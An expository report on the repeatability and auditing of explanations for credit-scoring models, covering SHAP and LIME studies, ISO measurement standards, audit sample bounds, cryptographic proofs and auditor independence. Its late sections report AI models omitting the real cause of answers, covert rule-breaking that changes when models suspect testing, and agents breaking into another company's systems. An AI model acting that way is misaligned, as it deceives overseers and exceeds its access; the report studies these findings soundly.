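| 14 categories | 2.25 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 43% | 19% |
| 4 categories | 3.10 | 2.41 | 2.15 | 51% | 14% |

For signed SHAP, the corrected figure hardly changes. Most of the rise from 1.79 to 3.10 is what chance would produce, although Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping removes much of the disagreement between the best tools. LIME gained more from the 56 categories, which suggests its lists often contained different features of the same kind.

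These corrections are approximate because the study doesn't give the size of each category, and unequal categories make chance matches more common. If one of the four categories held 70% of the features and the others 10% each, random lists would average 2.67 matches, more than the LIME lists had. One published figure must also be wrong. The study gives an average of 3.51 matches across all 36 pairs of lists with four categories. Given its figures for SHAP pairs and LIME pairs, SHAP and LIME lists would have to match each other on an average of 4.3 drivers, which is impossible because each list has only four.

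The researchers also measured how closely the drivers in two lists were correlated, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 45 for signed SHAP, 13 for LIME and 17 for random pairs of features. Identical choices could account for much of the signed-SHAP average, because 45% of the drivers in the signed-SHAP lists were identical and a feature's correlation with itself is 100. The average is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that these lists differ mainly by naming related features.

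Grouping still makes sense for a refusal notice, because an applicant learns more from "missed payments" than from three overlapping counts of late payments. But a vendor could raise its agreement score just by using broader categories. Testers should choose the categories before they see any results, and report both the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance.

### What the study leaves open

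Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no known right answers, so they could compare the tools with one another and with random features but could not tell whether any list contained the true main reasons. Their data provider also required them to hide some feature names from the companies. As a result, the companies could not fully use their knowledge of lending, and they could not translate drivers into the broader reasons given in notices. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's would.

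The companies ran their own tools and knew the study would compare them, so their results may be better than an ordinary customer would get. The researchers concealed which company produced which result and changed the labels between parts of the study, so readers cannot tell whether any company did well throughout. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the study. JPMorgan Chase is a large credit card lender and has an interest in whether regulators accept such tools. The research team's own open-source lists did about as well as the companies' lists, which is somewhat reassuring.

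The part of the study on refusal reasons reports no repeat runs, so nobody can tell whether two signed-SHAP lists differed because the companies had different set-ups or because each list would have changed on a second run. Different set-ups call for a common specification, while variation between runs calls for more samples.

Zest AI, one of the seven companies, later adapted the study's approach in *Model Explainability* (2025). It took applicants whom one of its own models would refuse, changed the values of the features behind one stated reason to those of approved borrowers, and ran the model and explainer again. When the reason was recent delinquencies, the score improved by an average of 28% and the reason fell 13 places in the ranking.

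The vendor tested its own explainer on its own model and no second tester took part, so this is not an independent replication. The fall in rank is also weak evidence, because if an explainer compares applicants with approved borrowers, any feature set to an approved borrower's value will usually get a small attribution, whether or not it was a main reason for the refusal. A stronger test would also replace features that the explainer did not name and check that this improves the score less.

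### Separating variation within and between testers

Laboratories that test materials have the same problem, and they solve it by having each laboratory repeat its test. In ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1981), the International Organization for Standardization already noted that tests on supposedly identical materials rarely give identical results. Its successor, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, is a standard in several parts with the number ISO 5725. It divides each result *y* into three terms:

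$$y=m+B+e$$

Here *m* is the general average, *B* is the laboratory's bias, which stays the same across its runs, and *e* is the random error of a single run. Repeatability depends only on *e*, while reproducibility depends on both *B* and *e*.

Suppose three auditors explain the same refusal and each runs her explainer twice. They report how many percentage points low savings added to the applicant's predicted risk.

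| Auditor | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 21 |

The variance of two results is half the square of their difference, so each auditor's variance is 2²/2 = 2. This is the repeatability variance, *s<sub>r</sub>*². The variance of the three averages is 25, but part of it comes from run-to-run error, because an average of two runs still has a variance of 2/2 = 1. Subtracting this leaves 24 for the differences between auditors, *s<sub>L</sub>*². The reproducibility variance, *s<sub>R</sub>*², is the sum of the two:

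$$s_r=\sqrt2\approx1.4,\qquad s_L^2=25-1=24,\qquad s_R=\sqrt{24+2}\approx5.1$$

ISO uses these figures to set limits on how far two results should differ. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, so the 95% limit is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation:

$$r=2.8\times1.4\approx4,\qquad R=2.8\times5.1\approx14$$

In 95% of cases, two runs by the same auditor should therefore differ by no more than about 4 points, and single runs by two different auditors by no more than about 14 points. If auditor A saw only her own results, she would think she knew the contribution of savings to within a few points. More runs would not reduce the disagreement between auditors much, since with 100 runs each, the standard deviation between their averages would still be √(24 + 2/100) = 4.9.

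How error is divided between bias (*B*) and random error (*e*) depends on which random steps each auditor repeats. If an auditor reuses one sample of background rows or fixes the seed, the resulting error is the same in every run and counts as bias. Two studies of the same explainer can therefore report very different repeatability, and readers can't compare the results unless both studies state which random steps they repeated.

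Three auditors are enough to illustrate the calculation but not to set a reliable limit. The estimated standard deviation of their averages is 5, but if their biases follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 31. With ten auditors and the same estimate, it would run from 3.4 to 9.1. Adding auditors is more useful here than adding runs, but each auditor needs at least two runs, as Blattner and colleagues showed when they had difficulty interpreting their results.

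### Designing a comparison of explanations

ISO limits its method to measurements that give a single value on a continuous scale, so it suits one feature's attribution but not a list of four reasons. For lists, testers can apply the same idea by comparing the average number of reasons that match when the same tester reruns the explainer with the average number that match between different testers. Suppose different testers' lists share 1.8 reasons on average. If reruns by the same tester share 3.6, differences between the testers' set-ups cause most of the disagreement. If reruns share only 1.9, random error could account for nearly all of it.

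Giving testers more freedom in stages can also help locate the source of a disagreement. In the first stage, all testers use the same model, applicants, background rows and feature subsets, but write their own code. Their results should match almost exactly, so any large difference points to a software mistake. In the second stage, they draw their own subsets, which adds sampling error. In the third, they also draw their own background rows from the same population. In the last stage, they choose their own explainers and backgrounds, as the companies did in the FinRegLab study. Differences at this stage may reflect different measurands as well as error.

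Testers who use the same method can share its errors, so the organiser should also include some cases with known answers. If a model is small enough, she can calculate the exact Shapley values and compare each tester's average with them. If the exact contribution of savings in the example is 16 points, auditor B's average is correct, A's is 5 points too low and C's is 5 points too high. If it is 21, C's average is correct and the average of all three auditors is 5 points too low.

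### What accredited laboratories must do

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. It requires a testing laboratory to identify what contributes to the uncertainty of its results and to evaluate that uncertainty. If the test method rules out a rigorous calculation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. The laboratory must report the uncertainty when, for example, this affects whether a result meets a specified limit. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent to do the tests it offers.

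A similar rule for explanations would require a tester to report the uncertainty whenever it could change the list of reasons. If savings contributed 5.0 points and loan size 4.8, with margins of ±1, a tester who listed savings as the fourth reason and left out loan size would have to include a warning.

A laboratory can underestimate its own uncertainty, because it may not know about its bias. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where this is possible and appropriate. One way is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and scores their results. A common score is

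$$z=\frac{x-X}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the value the organiser has assigned to the item, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action. Scores in between are a warning.

In the example, with an assigned value of 16 and σ = 2, the auditors' averages give scores of −2.5, 0 and 2.5, so A and C get a warning. If the organiser sets σ at 5, the scores are −1, 0 and 1, and all three pass. An organiser who bases σ on how widely the auditors disagree will tend to pass them however large the disagreement is. For refusal notices, it would be better to base σ on how large an error can be before it changes the reasons.

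The organiser of a comparison between explanation testers can calculate exact Shapley values for a small model, whereas a chemist preparing a reference sample has to measure or estimate its contents. The organiser can also send every tester an identical copy of the model, which won't degrade in transit. As with other known-answer tests, though, good results on a small model are only weak evidence about a model with 652 features.

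### Standards for explanations

The closest international document on explanations is the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). It describes methods and helps organisations choose among them for different purposes. Both the published version and the draft from earlier that year contain a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, but the draft's table of contents has no heading for measurement uncertainty, repeatability or comparisons between laboratories.

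Its definitions focus on what an audience understands rather than on measurement. It defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, so the same system can be explainable to an engineer but not to an applicant. It defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. This is close to faithfulness, but Alice's two contradictory lists could both do well on it, because each could lead a reader to expect a refusal.

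*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes accuracy, meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Neither document specifies a measurand, a number of repeat runs or a proficiency test for explanations. Laboratories could still apply the general methods of ISO 5725 and ISO/IEC 17025 to attributions once someone has written a test method precise enough for several laboratories to follow.

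### What testers should fix and publish

Such a method would have to settle at least the following points.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact saved version, a checksum to confirm that every tester has the same file, and the output to explain |
| Data | The applicants or the rule for selecting them, and how the software codes missing values and categories |
| Background | The reference population, the number of rows, the sampling rule and, where possible, the rows themselves |
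| Software | The explainer, its version and all its settings, including those left at their defaults |
| Seeds | A separate seed for each random step, and which steps change between runs |
| Sample budget | The number of feature subsets or variants, the number of runs and any rule for stopping early |
| Metric | Signed or absolute ranking, the number of reasons, any grouping of features, the measure of agreement and its chance level |

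A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Testers can compare checksums to check that they tested the same version of a model, because a lender may retrain its model between two tests without renaming it.

Testers should record every setting but should not make every setting identical, because testers who share software, background rows and seeds also share errors. To test reproducibility, the organiser should fix the model, the output, the applicants and the background population, which together define the quantity being measured. Each tester should then use their own code, seeds and sample of background rows, and publish these with their results so that others can trace the source of any disagreement.

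The organiser should also announce the metric and the number of runs in advance, and publish the result of every run. Otherwise a tester could run the explainer ten times and submit the two lists that agree best. If the loan records are confidential, the organiser can share them only with the testers and publish the other settings and the result of each run.

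## What an outside auditor can verify

Unlike the testers compared so far, an outside auditor often can't run the model herself, because lenders treat their models as trade secrets. She may see only which applicants the lender refused and the reasons it gave. She can't assume those reasons are accurate, because a provider who controls both the model and the explanation procedure can give misleading explanations.

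### Checking explanations against recorded decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much an auditor can learn from such records. It defines the explanation of a case *x* as a region *R<sub>x</sub>* around *x* and a simple rule *g<sub>x</sub>* that should make the same decisions as the model *f* throughout the region. Anchors, an explainer from 2018, fits this definition directly because it returns a range of values for each feature within which the model nearly always makes the same decision. For LIME and gradient methods, the region is a small neighbourhood of *x* and the rule is a linear formula.

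Suppose the lender tells Alice that it refuses applicants who missed a payment in the past year and whose debts exceed half their income. The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". The local loss is the probability that the rule and the model disagree about a random case *x*′ from the region:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

If the lender approved 6 of 20 such people, the local loss is about 0.3. The audit has five steps:

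1. The auditor sets a threshold γ, such as 0.1, for the local loss.
2. She receives *n* cases drawn at random from the population.
3. The lender reports the model's decision on each case.
4. The lender explains each decision, giving the region and the rule.
5. The auditor estimates the explainability loss, which is the share of cases whose local loss is γ or more.

The last step is the hard one, because the auditor can judge Alice's explanation only from other people in the sample who are in its region. If the region covers 2% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. If it covers 0.01%, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in an explainer's smallest region its locality, λ. A region that contained only Alice would have a local loss of zero, but the explanation would only repeat the decision.

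### How many cases an audit needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every auditing method fails on some explainers if it has too few cases. Let ε<sub>1</sub> be the relative error that the auditor tolerates in the threshold γ, ε<sub>2</sub> the error she tolerates in the final share, and ε the larger of the two. For any auditing method, there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which her estimate misses by more than this at least a third of the time, if

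$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are positive constants. The theorem applies when γ is below 1/3, both tolerances are below 1/48 and λ is smaller than ε<sub>2</sub>². For small tolerances the exponent is close to 1, so halving the smallest region almost doubles the number of cases the auditor needs. The proof constructs models that she cannot tell apart until she has seen enough cases from the same region, so she cannot make up for this by combining weak evidence from many regions that each contain only a case or two.

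They also describe a method that works when regions are large. The auditor splits her sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. The number of cases she needs is at most

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}\right)$$

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If every region covers at least 1% of applicants, γ is 0.1 and ε<sub>1</sub> is 0.2, the second term is 250,000. That many cases would be enough, up to the omitted factors, though an easier explainer might need far fewer.

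An example with three spheres, one inside another, shows how small regions can get. Each case has *d* features and is equally likely to lie on any of the spheres. The model refuses cases on the middle sphere and approves the rest. A linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere has to separate approvals from refusals with a flat boundary. The spheres curve too much for this over a wide region, and a region narrow enough to avoid the problem contains very little data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region, or the region covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the data.

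If a region covers a share *p* of the data, it takes 1/*p* random draws on average to see one other case in it.

| Features | Largest share covered by an accurate explanation | Average draws to see one other case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 20,000 |
| 16 | 1 in 14.3 million | 14.3 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 1.16 billion |

The full Give Me Some Credit dataset has ten features and 150,000 borrowers. If its data had this shape, the auditor would find about eight other borrowers in a region of the maximum size, too few to estimate the local loss with any precision. With the 20 features of the full German Credit dataset, she would almost certainly find none.

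Real loan records do not lie on spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from examples that practical explainers have tiny regions, mainly for images, but they think an auditor can check Anchors on tabular data with few features. The lower bound also describes a worst case, so a particular lender's explanations may be easier to audit. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later theoretical paper whose results apply to Anchors-type explanations, supports the conclusion that very small regions require very large samples.

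The bound assumes that the auditor cannot choose which cases she sees. It also doesn't cover Shapley methods, because a list of SHAP values specifies neither a region nor a rule for other applicants. An auditor can still only partly check SHAP explanations from records. If the lender discloses Alice's predicted risk and the background average, the auditor can confirm that the attributions add up to the difference between them, but not that the lender divided that difference correctly among the features.

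Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing this kind of audit necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explainer can have a low local loss and still mislead people in some other way.

### What more access makes checkable

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who pool their records cannot guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. The table compares four levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it.

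| Access | What the auditor can check | What she still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions and explanations | Whether a stated rule fits other recorded cases in its region | Whether SHAP or LIME attributions are correct |
| Free querying of the model's scores | Attributions, by calculating them herself with a margin of error; the effect of changing one feature | Whether the model she queries is the one that made the decisions |
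| The provider's explainer | Whether its results repeat with new seeds; whether the list Alice received is typical | Whether the background data is what the provider says it is |
| Model weights and data | Exact gradients, the background data, and faithfulness tests that need retraining | Whether her copy is the model in use, without a trustworthy record |

The auditor gains most from free querying, because she can create cases inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up. If she draws *n* random cases, the share of disagreements she observes is within Δ of the true share with probability at least 1 − 2e<sup>−2Δ²*n*</sup>. For an error of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence, she needs 738 cases, however many features the model has. But the local loss refers to real applicants, and many of the cases she creates may be unlike any of them.

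An auditor who can query the model freely can also check SHAP explanations. If the auditor samples background rows and feature orders together, as Merrick and Taly do, about 3,100 model outputs are enough to estimate one feature's attribution to within ±0.01, assuming the changes in output have a standard deviation of 0.2. The lender has to disclose its background data and return scores, not just decisions.

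A lender could answer the auditor's queries with a different model from the one that refused Alice. The auditor can resubmit old applications and compare the results, but matches on those cases don't prove the models are identical. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well auditors detect misreported responses. They trained 1,500 small classifiers with five input features, then trained a second set of networks as detectors to tell honest responses from misreported ones. They scored detectors by the chance of rating a random misreported response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

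Detectors given only the model's decisions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to all three of its hidden layers added about another 0.11. That brought the average to about 0.69, so the detectors were often wrong even with this much access.

More access helps some audits more than others. When auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor had enough computing power, while extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues did not test audits of explanations. If the lender answers honestly, I expect checking SHAP values to resemble measuring the group gap, because both involve estimating averages of the model's outputs.

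### Using explanations to reduce the number of queries

Explanations can also help an auditor learn about the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies audits that test whether changing one feature, such as a postcode, can ever change a lender's decision. The auditor chooses the queries, knows what type of model the lender uses, and receives a truthful explanation with every answer.

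Without explanations, an auditor can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If the decision differs in 5% of all such pairs, she needs to test 59 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one where it differs.

An auditor can check whether a linear model uses a feature with a single query if the explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the closest case that would get the opposite decision. The model's decision boundary is flat, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, so the difference between the two cases is proportional to the model's weights. Suppose the weights are 3 for debts, 4 for missed payments and 0 for a numerical postcode feature. The counterfactual might lower debts by 0.3 and missed payments by 0.4, but it will leave the postcode feature unchanged, so the auditor knows that the model ignores it.

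Anchors help less predictably. In the worst case, they give the auditor no more information than the decisions alone, but in an experiment on census income data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. The auditor changes one value on the path at a time to explore other branches, and stops when the feature she is looking for appears in a path.

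| Dataset | Depth of tree | Nodes in tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

This comparison somewhat favours the explanations. A tree can test a feature and reach the same decision on both branches, so finding the feature on a path doesn't prove that it ever changes a decision. Random testing stops only when a decision changes.

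These results are consistent with the lower bound for auditing explanations, because XAudit assumes that the explanations are true. If the lender answers every query with a model other than the one it actually uses, the auditor cannot detect it. As a remedy, Yadav and colleagues suggest that the lender give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries.

If only the explanations may be false, the auditor can test them, but this can take more work than the explanations save. Checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within 0.05 takes the 738 cases calculated above, while the random test, which uses no explanations, takes 59 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

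### When a true explanation tells an auditor little

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what someone learns about a model from a correct explanation. They start with all the models the lender might plausibly have and keep those that give the same prediction for Alice. Then they keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step leaves a less complex set of models. They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can match random labels (Rademacher complexity).

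Under this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. For example, even if an auditor learns the exact slope of the risk formula at Alice's savings, the model could still make almost any prediction for everyone else. The explanation rules out some models, but the rest are as flexible as before.

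Explanations become informative if the model is simple enough. SHAP values and anchors are informative for shallow decision trees, and gradients are informative for functions with small slopes and curvature. A lender can also supply more information. For example, it could state that each extra $1,000 of savings, up to $5,000, would lower Alice's risk by one to three percentage points. An auditor with query access can then add $5,000 to her savings in a query and check that the risk falls by 5 to 15 points.

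Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single cases would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. I think this is too strong a conclusion for refusal notices, because their definition measures how much an explanation reveals about the whole model. Alice's notice only has to give the reasons for one decision, and it can do that correctly without helping anyone predict another. But their result explains why an auditor who collects correct notices may still know very little about the lender's model.

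### Proving that the lender followed its stated method

Cryptography makes it possible to check an explanation without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights without disclosing them. For each application, it then sends the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets Alice verify that the lender calculated the decision and the explanation from the committed model with the agreed settings, and she learns nothing else about the weights.

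ExpProof also prevents the lender from choosing a convenient random seed. The lender commits to one random number in advance, and Alice sends another with her application. The sum of the two determines LIME's random variants, so neither side can control the result.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so the lender proves only that LIME's final linear formula is close to the best possible fit. On three datasets, including German Credit, the proofs for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check, and were no larger than 13 kilobytes. Proofs for a variant that first searches for the nearest point where the decision changes took nearly five minutes. The models were small, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees. Lenders' models may be much larger, and the experiments do not show how long proofs for those would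 take or how large they would be.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof does not make an explanation faithful or stable, and that it does not protect against a lender that trained the model itself to mislead. Sampling error also remains, because their experiments used 300 random variants per explanation. If Alice applied again with a new random number, she could get different reasons with an equally valid proof.

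### Who pays auditors and who grants access

An auditor with full access may still hesitate to publish bad results if the provider pays her. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias results in management's favour. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

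In late 2026, the public debate about AI auditors is about developers of large language models rather than lenders, but the problems are similar. In September 2026, California passed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators. The legislator behind both laws pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

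Refusing payment from AI companies removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from these companies. But METR discloses that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR also reports that the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic.

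*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises evaluators' links to industry through donors and former employees. Its follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop companies from using future access to influence current evaluations.

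The companies also decide how long evaluators get and what they see. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five working days for one evaluation but got four, NPR reports. AEF-1 says that at least 20 are often necessary. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report (Goyal and colleagues). According to the access table, an auditor would need more access than this to recalculate a single SHAP value.

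Publication is another point of dispute. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval rights over the full text. In an explanation audit, a similar redaction could remove the background data or settings that others need to repeat the calculation.

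### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026).

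In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

None of these commitments concerns explanations of individual decisions. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord as asking auditors to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. The accord also places no duty on a bank that scores loan applicants.

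Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord defines neither who qualifies as an auditor nor what independence requires, and recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers from such rules. The gap is real, since NDTV Profit describes much the same one, but Desai's commercial interest is relevant when judging the proposed remedy.

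A legal duty to hire auditors can also achieve little if its scope is wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A rule on explanation audits could fail in the same way if it let the lender choose the background data and required the auditor only to check the arithmetic.

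## Repeatability of explanations for language models

Explanations of large language models raise the same questions about error as explanations of credit models, but they are harder to test. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers have no labels such as "savings" or "loan size", so researchers often have to find the model's parts before they can measure how much each part matters.

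| Explanation | What it contains | A repeat measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level attributions | A score for each word of the input | Explain the same text again, with the same model or a retrained one |
| Written reasoning | The steps that the model writes before its answer | Run the same prompt again and compare the stated reasons |
| Autoencoder features | Separate parts into which a small extra network splits the activations | Train the extra network again with a new seed and match the parts |
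| Circuits | The internal connections behind one behaviour | Search again with a new sample of prompts and compare the connections |
| Text translations | A description in words of one activation | Translate the same activation again, or those of neighbouring tokens |

### Word scores in retrained models

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, measured how much word scores change when only the training seed changes. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to tell news reports from opinion articles. They kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and generated explanations only for articles that all 100 put in the same category. With about 1,000 test articles and an accuracy of around 90%, two models' accuracies could differ by almost two percentage points without the difference being significant.

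Let *a<sub>s,w</sub>* be the score of word *w* in the explanation of model *s*, and *ā<sub>w</sub>* the word's average over all the models. An earlier proposal from the same group compared a signal *S* with a noise *N*:

$$S=\operatorname{Var}_w(\bar a_w),\qquad N=\operatorname{Mean}_w\bigl(\operatorname{Var}_s(a_{s,w})\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{S}{N}$$

The signal is how much the average scores differ between words, and the noise is how much one word's score differs between models. Two invented pairs of models illustrate what the signal-to-noise ratio does not measure.

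| Word | Pair 1, model A | Pair 1, model B | Pair 2, model A | Pair 2, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Fourth | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Both pairs have a signal of 1.33, a noise of 8 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.17. But the models in pair 1 agree on the top two words, while those in pair 2 have no top word in common. Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer to correlate each explanation with the average explanation, which gives 1 for pair 1 and 0.45 for pair 2. However, the correlation does not account for the difference of 4 between the models in pair 1 on every word.

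They compute the average explanation from 90% of the models and compare the other 10% with it, so that no explanation counts towards its own reference. After converting each correlation ρ to *F* = arctanh(ρ), which makes the values roughly normal, they give an interval for the average over *m* models:

$$\tanh\!\left(\bar F\pm\frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

Here *F̄* is the mean of the converted values and σ̂ is their standard deviation. If *F̄* is 0.87 and σ̂ is 0.3, the average correlation across 100 models is 0.70, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.73. A reader who sees an explanation from only one model needs the range for single models, which is much wider, at about 0.26 to 0.90.

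The results depended on how much of the network was trained. When only the final classification part was trained, the seven-word explanations of a 51-word article used just ten different words across all 100 models. When the whole network was trained, most of the article's words appeared in at least one model's explanation. As with SHAP, part of this variation reflects real differences between the models.

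### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester can run the same prompt many times and count how often each reason appears, but the model may leave out the same cause of its answer every time. The tester therefore also has to change a suspected cause and check whether the model mentions it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When asked for a random odd number, the model always gave one. When the instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Anyone comparing these outputs would have found them consistent but missed the cause. The paper calls the behaviour on this prompt brittle, so the case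 shows that such omissions happen but not how often.

A model's written reasoning can still partly cause its behaviour, even if the reasoning is an incomplete account of that behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, on models whose reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Removing those mentions made covert rule-breaking more frequent, and adding them made it less frequent.

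Newer models may put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reliability figure for one model's written reasoning may therefore be too favourable for its successor.

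### How many autoencoder features recur

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It approximates each activation *h* by a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list *z* holds the strength of each feature, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature in activation space. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* until *ĥ* is close to *h*. Researchers then label each feature by examining the text that activates it, such as percentage signs after numbers.

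Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 features and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Because features have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them across the two autoencoders and maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were paired with the same feature in the other autoencoder and both cosines were at least 0.7.

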